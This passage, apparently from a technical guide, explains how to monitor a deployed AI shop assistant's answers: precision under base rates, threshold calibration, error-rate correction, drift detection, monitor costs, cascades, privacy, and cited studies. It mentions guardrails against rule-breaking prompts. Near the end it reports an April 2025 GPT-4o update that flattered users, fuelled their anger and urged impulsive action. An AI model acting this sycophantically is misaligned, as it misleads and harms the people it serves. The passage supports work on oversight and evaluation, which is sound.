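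The shop starts with odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which gives 18 to 99, the same 15%. For half of the flags to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 99. With a recall of 90%, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.9%.

The same monitor has a very different precision when errors are more common:

| Share of answers that are bad | Precision, false alarm rate 5% | Precision, false alarm rate 1% |
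|---|---|---|
| 1% (the shop) | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 35% (as in TRIVIA+) | 91% | 98% |
| 50% (as in HaluEval) | 95% | 99% |

A vendor who tested this monitor on equal numbers of good and bad answers could truthfully advertise a precision of 95%. The shop should instead ask for the recall and false alarm rate, then calculate precision from its own base rate. It could also use the table to decide which subjects to switch alarms on for. If 10% of its answers about warranties are wrong, and the monitor's error rates are the same for that subject, two out of three warranty alarms will be correct.

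### Setting a threshold from labelled answers

The shop can change the false alarm rate by moving the threshold. If it tries several thresholds on a few hundred labelled answers and keeps the best one, that threshold will tend to do worse on new answers. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, which adds a margin to allow for this.

Staff first label a sample of answers, called the calibration set. Low scores are bad in this example, so a higher threshold flags more answers. The method chooses the highest threshold λ that satisfies

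n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of good answers in the calibration set, R(λ) is the share of them that score below λ, and ε is the highest false alarm rate the shop will accept. If k good answers score below λ, then R(λ) is k/n and the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next good answer as a false alarm in advance.

With 999 good answers and a target of 5%, k can be at most 49, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 5%. Staff sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 50th. If that score is 0.62, the monitor flags every answer that scores below it. With only 18 good answers, even a threshold that flagged none of them would give 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold would meet the 5% target. A target of 1% needs at least 99 good answers.

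The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets staff might have drawn. With 999 good answers, the real false alarm rate will usually fall between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or between 3,700 and 6,300 false alarms a day for the shop. A stricter version of the method replaces the left side of the formula with an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate. To be 95% sure of staying within 5%, the shop would need a threshold that flags only about 35 of the 999 good answers. That threshold would be lower, so the monitor would miss more errors.

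The shop could instead limit missed errors by applying the same formula to the wrong answers in the calibration set and choosing the lowest threshold that qualifies. With 99 wrong answers and a target of missing at most 10%, the shop can allow up to nine to be missed. As with training a classifier, collecting enough wrong answers is hard when only 1% of answers are wrong.

Both guarantees require the calibration answers to come from the same distribution as the live ones. If staff labelled answers in October and the shop starts selling furniture in January, the guarantees no longer apply, and staff can't tell this from the formula. The guarantees also don't apply if staff build the calibration set from complaints, which aren't a random sample of the live answers.

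### Tests of the simple threshold

Schirmer and colleagues first tested these thresholds on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and an older Mistral model with 7 billion parameters solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled each final answer by comparing it with the known solution. The monitor's scores came from an external verifier, a Qwen model trained to judge each step of a mathematical argument, and the monitor didn't use the known solution.

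The rival method, e-valuator, uses a sequential test, which reassesses the evidence after each step. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a wrong solution than in a correct one, and raises an alarm when that ratio passes a cutoff. For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the cutoff is 1/0.05, or 20. Developers have to train a separate classifier for every step to estimate the ratio. A second version uses additional correct solutions to set a less cautious cutoff.

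The researchers tried targets from 5% to 50%. The two simple thresholds and the second version of e-valuator met their guarantees. The first version had the highest recall at low targets, but it exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. E-valuator tended to catch more wrong solutions overall, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised the alarm about halfway through. Stopping early saves computing time on a long mathematical argument, but it would matter less for a two-sentence answer.

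Two further tests used harmful text. The first used conversations in which people hired to attack a model tried to provoke harmful replies, and the score was Llama Guard's probability of "safe" after each turn. The second used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and the score came from a small Qwen model that its developers had trained on FineHarm's training examples. The monitors stayed within their false alarm targets in both tests. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm but below 80% on the conversations. E-valuator's second version had the highest recall on the conversations, and the simple thresholds had the highest on FineHarm, so the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of statistical method.

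In a final comparison, the researchers kept the same methods but changed the score. On Mistral's mathematics solutions, they replaced the external verifier with the model's own log-probabilities, scoring each step by its least probable token. At a false alarm target of about 30%, recall was above 90% with the verifier and about 50% with log-probabilities. Flagging 30% of solutions at random would have caught about 30% of the errors, so the log-probabilities were only modestly informative. If the shop got the same results, it would have 29,700 false alarms a day with either score, but it would catch more than 900 errors with the verifier and about 500 with log-probabilities.

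When the researchers limited missed errors instead, the method again met its targets, but the false alarm rate was high, and higher for Claude than for Mistral. This may be because Claude's few errors were harder for the verifier to distinguish from its correct work. The paper connects the difference with Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that explanation is less likely because the false alarm rate is a share of correct solutions, so having more of them doesn't raise it directly.

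### From the flag rate to the error rate

The monitor flags 5,850 of the shop's 100,000 answers, or 5.85%. A manager who reported this as the assistant's error rate would overstate it almost sixfold. The flags consist of errors that the monitor caught and good answers that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = recall × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

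error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

This recovers the true 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The formula requires accurate values for recall and the false alarm rate, and at the shop a small mistake in the second ruins the result:

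| False alarm rate the shop assumes | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6.0% | −0.2% |

If staff measured the false alarm rate on 1,000 good answers, the result could easily be off by half a percentage point by chance. A mistake in recall affects the estimate less. If the shop assumed a recall of 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would be 1.1%.

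Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has the same problem with users' posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's system, in which a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. If that share is 0.1% and the model's false alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of its detections are false. The team therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches 10% of the measured rate, compared with 85% at the shop.

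Applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to another model's answers is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The correction made the error worse because it divides by the judge's recall minus its false alarm rate, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The shop should therefore remeasure its monitor's error rates whenever it changes the assistant's model.

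### Combining many scores with a few labels

Staff can also estimate the error rate without a monitor, by labelling 1,000 random answers and counting the errors. They would expect to find 10, but could easily find 6 or 14 by chance. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample like this with the monitor's verdicts on all the other answers.

In its simplest form, the method subtracts the monitor's overcount in the labelled sample from the flag rate. Suppose the monitor flagged 60 of the 1,000 labelled answers and staff found 11 errors. The monitor overcounted by 49 answers, or 4.9 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is the 5.85% flag rate minus 4.9 points, or 0.95%. Staff don't need to know the monitor's recall or false alarm rate to calculate this.

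A more flexible version gives the monitor a weight, w:

error rate = error rate in sample + w × (flag rate for all answers − flag rate in sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the monitor. With a weight of 0.15, the estimate is 1.1% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 6.0%), or 1.08%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed weight, even if the monitor is biased. The weight affects only how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true value.

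*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for this and proves that, in large samples, the simple version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The first four rows below apply those formulas to the shop, assuming that staff label 1,000 answers and the true error rate is 1%. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, in percentage points.

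| Method | Standard error, false alarm rate 5% | Standard error, false alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors in a random sample | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Count errors in 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers | 0.17 | 0.15 |

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the shop would do better to ignore the monitor than to use either the Rogan–Gladen correction or a weight of 1. Even the best weight, about 0.15, barely improves on simple counting, because so few of the monitor's flags are correct.

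In the last row, staff use the monitor to choose which answers to label. Suppose 77 of the 500 flagged answers are wrong (15.4%), and 1 of the 500 unflagged ones (0.2%). Flagged answers make up 5.85% of the total and unflagged ones 94.15%, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.0585 × 15.4% + 0.9415 × 0.2%, or about 1.1%. Compared with a random sample that takes the same staff time, this nearly halves the standard error, because most errors are in flagged answers and the random sample would include only about 58 flagged answers.

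In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied such designs on four collections of human judgments. They recommend starting more cautiously, with staff dividing answers into bands by score and sampling each band in proportion to its size. With ten bands, adding a correction like prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests, because the banding already captured most of the information in the scores. Sampling some bands more heavily sometimes improved the estimates further, but made them worse when the scores were confident and wrong. If the shop labelled 950 flagged answers and only 50 unflagged ones, a single error among the 50 would add 1.9 percentage points to its estimated error rate.

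When there are very few labels, it can help to restrict the monitor's recall and false alarm rate to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled answers to set upper and lower bounds on both, and estimates them together with the error rate. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less erratic. A version that does this separately for answers with different levels of judge confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative.

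### When a judge compares two versions

The shop may also want to know whether new instructions have improved the assistant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how a judge's scores can be misleading here even when they agree closely with people's. In a constructed example, a student tests instructions that make an assistant write more plainly. The new answers are really 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but they are shorter, and the judge is biased towards long answers, so it scores them 0.08 points lower than the old ones. When the student labels 15 answers of each kind, the judge's agreement with those labels is 0.83 out of 1, which most people would find reassuring. Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels to estimate an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

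The judge generally ranked answers well, so its agreement was high, but its bias affected one version more than the other. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores even when the agreement looks good. Staff should label a random sample of answers, and shouldn't use that sample to improve the judge's instructions.

Whether the judge is worth using depends on the squared correlation between its scores and people's. In Arawjo's simulations, a value of 0.4 made each human label as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge, and values below 0.2 brought little or no gain. For the shop's monitor, the squared correlation is 0.13 if the false alarm rate is 5% and 0.42 if it is 1%. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each version. That is too few for the shop, whose errors are so rare that 30 random answers would contain none about three times in four.

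### Detecting a change

Estimating the error rate every day would take a lot of labelling, so many companies watch the monitor's scores instead and investigate when they move. The simplest tool is a control chart. Suppose a company's daily flag rate has averaged 5.85%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The company sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 5.25% and 6.45%, and investigates any day when the rate falls outside them.

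Some control charts calculate their limits from the binomial distribution, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains. For 100,000 independent answers, this method would give a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. The shop would then get an alarm on many ordinary Mondays, because customers ask different questions after a weekend. Limits based on past days include that variation.

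A control chart can miss a small rise that persists. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954, adds up small excesses from day to day. Each day, the shop subtracts 5.95%, the average flag rate plus a small allowance, from that day's rate and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, here 1.0.

| Day | Flag rate | Excess over 5.95% | Running total |
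|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 6.2% | 0.25 | 1.05 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5, although no single day came close to the control chart's limit of 6.45%.

A limit such as 1.0 is hard to choose well. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that the classic methods calculate it from a known or simple distribution of normal data, which companies rarely have for generated text. Copying a limit from another system doesn't solve the problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. The shop would have to set the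 limit from several weeks of its own flag rates.

### Two explanations for the same rise

Suppose the flag rate rises from 5.85% to 6.7% and both charts raise an alarm. The assistant may be making twice as many errors. But the monitor's false alarm rate may instead have risen from 5% to about 5.9%, perhaps because its supplier updated it or because customers have started asking about furniture. The flag rate is identical in the two cases:

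| | Errors doubled | False alarm rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,800 | 900 |
| Good answers flagged | 4,900 | 5,800 |
| All flags | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Precision | 27% | 13% |

Fresh labels can distinguish these cases, which no analysis of the flag rate can do. If staff read 300 of the flagged answers, they should find about 81 errors in the first case and 40 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have rerun the labelling on the same posts and sent those that most influence the estimate to experts.

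Rerunning the monitor on old labelled answers is quicker, but it can detect only changes in the monitor itself. It would miss an unchanged monitor making more mistakes on questions about furniture, because the old answers don't cover that topic.

Errors can also increase while the flag rate stays steady. Suppose errors double to 2,000 a day, but the new ones are of a kind the monitor can't detect, so it still catches only 900. It would flag 5,800 answers instead of 5,850, and its precision would still be about 15%, so labelling flagged answers would reveal nothing unusual. But if staff labelled 500 unflagged answers, they would find about six errors, where they used to find one or none. This is a good reason to keep labelling some unflagged answers even when every chart looks normal.

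If the monitor gives each answer a probability of being wrong, staff can use the same labels to check those probabilities. About 20% of the answers given a probability of 0.2 should be wrong. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that raises an alarm when the probabilities stop matching the outcomes.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference for the alarm itself. At each step, the method takes a few labelled answers and a larger number judged only by a second model. It estimates the average error rate since monitoring began and raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on that average exceeds a limit. The company sets the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, which was 25% in most of the tests.

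In one test, a small Qwen model answered exam-style questions, with one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. After step 200, the researchers switched to questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, while a version that used only the labels raised it at step 530. With more accurate judges the alarm came earlier, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1.

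The unlabelled answers saved some time, but the alarm was still slow. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period, because a long run of good days outweighs recent errors. If the shop's error rate doubled from 1% to 2% after 300 normal days, the average would take another 300 days to reach 1.5%. The shop could avoid this by starting a new average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

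## How do cost and delay decide which monitors run?

The calculations so far are based on a monitor checking all 100,000 of the shop's daily answers. Checking them all costs less than a cent a day with a sentiment analyser but could cost more than $3,000 with an LLM judge. Delays range from a fraction of a millisecond to nearly 20 seconds.

### What each monitor costs the shop

Most prices depend on the length of the text. Suppose a typical question has 200 characters, the answer has 300 characters (about 60 tokens) and the help page has 2,000 characters. The assistant's prompt has 1,000 tokens. An LLM judge reads 3,000 tokens, including its instructions, the policy and the order record, and writes 85 tokens. The judge's token counts are close to those in *HalluJudge* (2026), which measured judges on comments about computer code.

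| Monitor | Information needed | Typical delay | Cost per 100,000 answers | Share of traffic it can cover | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analyser | Answer | 0.2 ms, rented server | Under $0.01 | All | Pleasant falsehoods |
| Safety classifier | Answer, often the question | 8 to over 57 ms, H100, February 2026 | $15 | All | Harmless-sounding falsehoods |
| Log-probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none | About $26 | All, if the supplier provides them | Confident errors |
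| Five extra samples | More answers from the model | At least the time to write another answer | $1,300 | A sample | Errors the model repeats |
| Groundedness checker | Help page, question, answer | 60 ms, A100, October 2026 | €52 | All answers with a source | Errors in the page |
| Record lookup | Company database | 1.5 ms, October 2026 | Under $0.01 | All answers with a matching record | Claims that no record covers |
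| Automated Reasoning checks | Policy translated into rules | 5–15 s | $34 | Answers the rules cover | Mistakes in the rules |
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions require | 4–18 s | $34 to $3,425 | A sample, or all with a cheap model | Errors it shares with the assistant |

The delays were measured on different hardware and texts, so small differences between rows mean little. Rathmayr and colleagues, who measured the 60-millisecond delay, warn against comparing delays from different machines. For the same reason, *HALT* (2026), which describes a detector based on log-probabilities, gives no timings.

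The costs for the sentiment analyser and the record lookup cover only server time, at $0.202 an hour, the price *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives for a small AWS server. The lookup delay is the median from *StateMirror* (2026), which checks a coding assistant's planned actions against the files that exist. About 5% of its checks took longer than 307 milliseconds. Keeping the shop's records current would cost far more than looking them up.

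*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) timed the safety classifiers on one prompt at a time. Small encoders took 8 to 15 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma took more than 57. Each request takes longer on a busy server. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), one A100 handled 194 requests a second, enough to check the shop's daily answers in under nine minutes, but the median request took 480 milliseconds.

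The $15 for safety classification is based on the August 2026 list price in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Automated Reasoning checks are slow but cheap, at $0.17 per 1,000 units. The groundedness price is from the July 2026 European list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* and covers the page, question and answer together. If the search returned five help pages instead of one, the daily bill would rise from €52 to about €190.

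A company that runs its own checker can reduce the cost of checking answers against long pages by having a smaller model read the pages. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a large language model extracts the claims from the short answer without reading the source. An entailment model with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with up to 31 pieces of the source, so an answer with two claims needs up to 62 comparisons.

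For the uncertainty monitors, *HalluSAE* (2026) estimates that log-probabilities add 10% to the computation needed for an answer, while SelfCheckGPT with five samples takes five times as much computation as the answer. The table applies those ratios to an assistant on GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Using GPT-6 Sol as a judge would cost $685 a day, compared with $34 for GPT-6 Luna and $3,425 for GPT-6 Astra. This hundredfold price range is a poor guide to how many errors each model would catch at the shop. OpenAI discounts reused input, so if 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens were the same every time, Sol's daily bill would fall to about $235.

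Having staff review flags can cost more than running all but the most expensive of these monitors. If each flag takes one minute to review and staff cost $20 an hour, reviewing the 5,850 daily flags from the monitor in the previous section would take 97.5 hours and cost $1,950 a day.

### Blocking, streaming and later review

A monitor that can block an answer has to finish before the customer sees the answer, so every customer waits, including the 99% whose answers are good. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system with a target of finishing 90% of its checks within 100 milliseconds. Its model writes only one token, "allow" or "block", and reuses stored processing of the instructions that are the same for every request. The system also rejects requests above a length limit, which make up 2.1% of its traffic. At that rate, the shop would reject requests from 2,100 customers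 a day without assessing them.

Short verdicts save the most time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a safety classifier that reasons in writing with the paper's own classifier, which gives only a label. The reasoning classifier wrote about 238 tokens and took about 10 seconds, while the label-only classifier took 68 milliseconds and was more accurate on answers. *Protect* (2025) describes a compromise: the model writes its verdict before its explanation, and the software acts on the verdict at once and logs the explanation. The drawback of this order is that the verdict can't draw on the explanation.

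Suppose every answer the shop blocks, right or wrong, leads the customer to contact staff. To stop 900 errors, the shop has to pay for 5,850 contacts, so blocking saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than 6.5 times as much as a contact. A leaked home address probably costs that much, but a wrong kettle colour does not.

Checking an answer while the model is still writing it reduces the wait. The monitor in *SentGuard* (2026) checks completed sentences while the model writes the next ones, and the customer sees only those that pass. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), if the monitor is slower than the model, text appears at the monitor's pace. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that checking every token adds 2.3 milliseconds per token on one graphics card. That adds about 0.14 seconds to a 60-token answer and 1.2 seconds to a 512-token one.

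A false alarm during streaming cuts a good answer short. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that streaming monitors tend to stop sensitive but harmless text because they can't see what comes next. If the assistant writes, "Business accounts have 60 days, but you have 30," a monitor that checks every token might stop it at "60 days". A monitor that waits for the end of the sentence would see the correct limit.

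Reviewing answers later causes no delay, and a false alarm takes only a minute of staff time. However, a wrong answer will already have reached the customer, and how much that matters depends on how soon she acts on it. If the assistant's answer gives her 90 days to return a kettle, the shop can send a correction the next morning, weeks before the real deadline, but it can't take back a leaked address. The shop could therefore block suspected leaks and review suspected policy errors afterwards. Later review can also be cheaper, because AWS offers some models at half price for work that can wait.

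### Choosing which answers to check

If the shop can't afford to judge every answer, it can judge a random sample. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, says that 5% to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend. With GPT-6 Sol, judging 5% would cost about $34 a day. The sample would contain about 50 of the day's 1,000 wrong answers, so most customers who received a wrong answer would get no correction.

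Even the trend can be hard to see. Suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. If the assistant's error rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, the number of flagged answers in a daily sample of 5,000 would rise from about 293 to about 314. That count could easily vary by 17 by chance, so one day's sample wouldn't reveal the change.

The shop will find more errors if it concentrates on risky answers. Langfuse suggests running free checks on everything, then sending the judge every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. One such check flags numbers in the answer that don't appear in the source. It would flag "90 days" if the help page contained only "30 days", but it would also flag "you have ten days left", which is correct for a customer who bought her kettle 20 days ago.

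A sample aimed at risky answers overstates the error rate unless the shop reweights it, as with the 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers in the previous section. If the number check flags 8,000 answers and staff review 1,000 of them, each error they find represents eight errors among the flagged answers.

In general, a sampled answer's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the software has to record that chance. Complaints can't be reweighted this way because nobody knows how likely each customer was to complain.

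### A cascade on the shop's numbers

In a cascade, the second monitor checks only the outputs that the first one flags. Suppose the first has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, as before, and the shop sends the 5,850 flagged outputs to an LLM judge with 95% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | Wrong answers | Good answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first monitor | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
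| Also flagged by the judge | 855 | 495 | 63% |

The cascade catches 855 of the 1,000 errors, an overall recall of 85.5%. If the judge worked alone and read every output, it would catch 950 errors but raise 9,900 false alarms, a precision of about 9%.

GPT-6 Sol can judge the 5,850 flagged answers for about $40. This leaves staff 1,350 to review, which saves 75 hours, or $1,500. It also makes blocking easier to justify, because a wrong answer now has to cost only about 1.6 times as much as a contact with staff for blocking to break even.

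These figures assume that the judge is as accurate on flagged answers as on the rest. In practice, the judge is more likely to fail a good answer if the first monitor has wrongly flagged it. Both might reject "You have ten days left", for example, since no help page contains it. If the judge wrongly failed 40% of the good answers it received, 1,980 false alarms would remain and precision would fall to 30%. Its false alarm rate across all traffic could still be 10%, so the shop has to test the judge on answers that the first monitor has flagged.

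The 100 errors that the first monitor misses never reach the judge, and if both monitors check answers against the same outdated page, the judge may also pass some of the errors that the first monitor caught. The shop could instead run both monitors on every answer and flag any answer that either one marks as wrong. If the monitors made mistakes independently, recall would rise to 99.5%, but there would be about 14,400 false alarms a day.

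*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* shows that a cascade can fail on unfamiliar text. Its cascade paired a classifier that is cheap to run with a small language model to detect prompts that try to make a model break its rules. The F1 score was 0.91 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. Treating more cases as uncertain raised the score on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.57.

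### A two-pass audit of a medical assistant

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used a cascade to audit an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, a research prototype that runs entirely on an Android phone or tablet. The audit gave nine combinations of model and instructions the same 2,989 questions, along with the relevant guideline passages.

Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations, first passed or failed each answer. GPT-5 then reread every failed answer and classified the faults. Ren counted contradictions of the passages and unsupported medical claims as hallucinations, but not omissions or refusals. GPT-5 confirmed 99 hallucinations (3.3%) for the combination Ren chose for the app.

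The second pass was necessary because Lynx marked many acceptable answers as failures. Ren reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx, but the paper's own counts imply about 0.47 to 0.93, excluding a few answers that GPT-5 labelled unclear. Either way, counting every Lynx failure as a hallucination would have overstated the hallucination rate.

The audit is much less informative about the errors Lynx missed. For each combination, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the roughly 2,800 answers Lynx passed, then extrapolated. For one version of a large Qwen model, this raised the estimated hallucination rate from 0.97% to 96%. Ren rejects the higher figure because GPT-5 penalised long answers for including sound medical advice that wasn't in the three supplied passages.

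That explanation is plausible, but the main audit counted unsupported claims as hallucinations too, so Lynx may have missed many of them. If it did, the 0.97% is too low. Ren claims that the audit shares no blind spot with the models it tests, because GPT-5 belongs to a different model family. The design can't show this, since GPT-5 never checked most of the answers that Lynx passed. The sample was also so small that even if all 50 answers had been correct, up to about 6% of the passed answers, or 170 of 2,800, could have been wrong. Clinicians would need to check a larger sample to settle the question.

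### Cheap scores for routing answers

*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a very cheap first stage. The program measures how much of an answer's wording and how many of its numbers appear in the source. A simple formula combines these measurements into a risk score, which the company uses to accept the answer, send it for review or pass it to a stronger checker.

On ordinary processors, the program took 6.22 milliseconds per answer on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, while two model-based checkers took 146 and 223 milliseconds. The checkers also ranked the answers less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.560 and 0.655 against the program's 0.798, though Liu and colleagues caution that better settings might improve them. Using a standard measure of word overlap alone gave an AUROC of 0.792 in 3.64 milliseconds, so the program's extra measurements added little.

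Of the 10% of answers that the program ranked riskiest and sent for review, 74.8% were bad, compared with 34.9% of all answers. Of the half it ranked safest, 14.1% were bad. The program was worse at ranking question-answering responses alone, which are more like the shop's answers. Overall, 17.8% of those responses were bad, including 46.7% of the riskiest tenth and 6.7% of the safest half. If the program ranked the shop's answers equally well, accepting the safest half without further checks would let through about 190 of the 1,000 daily errors.

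The program can't catch contradictions that reuse the source's words, and it can fail badly on new material. Liu and colleagues trained a version of it on five of six collections of answers and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. Its average AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than chance. On RAGTruth it was 0.218, so the program usually ranked good answers as riskier than bad ones. Counting the words in each answer that were missing from the source averaged 0.644 and needed no training.

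Training on 50 labelled answers from the target collection raised the average to 0.665, and training on 200 raised it to 0.685. The shop would therefore do better to start with the simple count and switch to a trained version only after testing it on the shop's own answers. Liu and colleagues also recommend regularly checking a sample of accepted answers, which would reveal errors that the first stage misses.

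### Sending conversations to an outside monitor

An outside monitor needs a copy of the conversation, and a judge that checks return deadlines also needs the order record. The shop may therefore give a second company its customers' names, addresses and purchases, and the monitoring logs may store another copy. If the shop sends only a 5% sample to be judged, it shares 5,000 conversations a day instead of 100,000.

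Running the monitor on the shop's own servers keeps data in the shop only if every part of the monitor runs there. Companies can host Langfuse's software themselves, but it still sends conversations to whichever judge model they choose. If an outside supplier runs that model, the data leaves the shop.

The shop could remove personal details before sending text to the judge. AWS's US list price for this is $0.10 per 1,000 text units, or about $20 a day for the shop's questions and answers. GLiNER Guard can detect personal details on a company's own hardware. But if the software removes the purchase date, the judge cannot check the return deadline. The shop could calculate the deadline itself and send the judge only the result, without the customer's name or order number.

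Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, offers stronger protection but uses a lot of computing resources. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested it for monitors that look for attempts to make a model break its rules. Running Llama Guard separately under encryption required about 140 GiB of extra memory and a second H200, an expensive graphics processor. Sharing the encrypted data between the assistant and the monitor saved memory but cut the number of requests they could handle at once from 16 to 8. The monitor caused no extra delay, because it finished before the assistant had written its 200-token answer.

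Ren's medical assistant keeps every question on the device, which protects patients' privacy but prevents the developer from monitoring live answers unless the nurses choose to share them. On a high-end tablet with the default settings, a typical answer took about 43 seconds.

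## What have monitors caught and missed in live use?

Vendors publish many descriptions of monitors but very few tests of them on live traffic. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 claim that the method or tool works in production but report no formal evaluation. Another 24 report tests on collected data or controlled studies with practitioners, and only nine evaluate a monitor in a live system.

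The researchers searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, which produced 7,186 items. After they removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the full texts, 60 remained. Following citations to and from those 60 added another 34. Each method had to have some connection to practitioners or real deployment, so a benchmark test alone wasn't enough for inclusion. This makes the shortage of live tests more striking than it would be in a general survey of research.

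The counts still have limits. A company may have tested its monitor privately, and the review excludes web pages whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors. It also includes only one blog post, although companies often use blogs to describe their systems and failures.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which 50 of the 94 sources cover. Of these sources, 46 are outside academic journals and conferences, and 33 are product websites. The websites tend to report how widely customers use a product, not how accurate it is. One vendor, Superwise, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but that figure doesn't measure how many false outputs it caught. Naveed and colleagues cite four of the nine live evaluations as examples, and only one of the four, an evaluation of a set of safety classifiers, is for generative AI. Generated text is also harder to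 evaluate than a conventional prediction, because a person may have to judge whether it is correct.

### Flattering answers from GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

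Before release, the model did well on prepared tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

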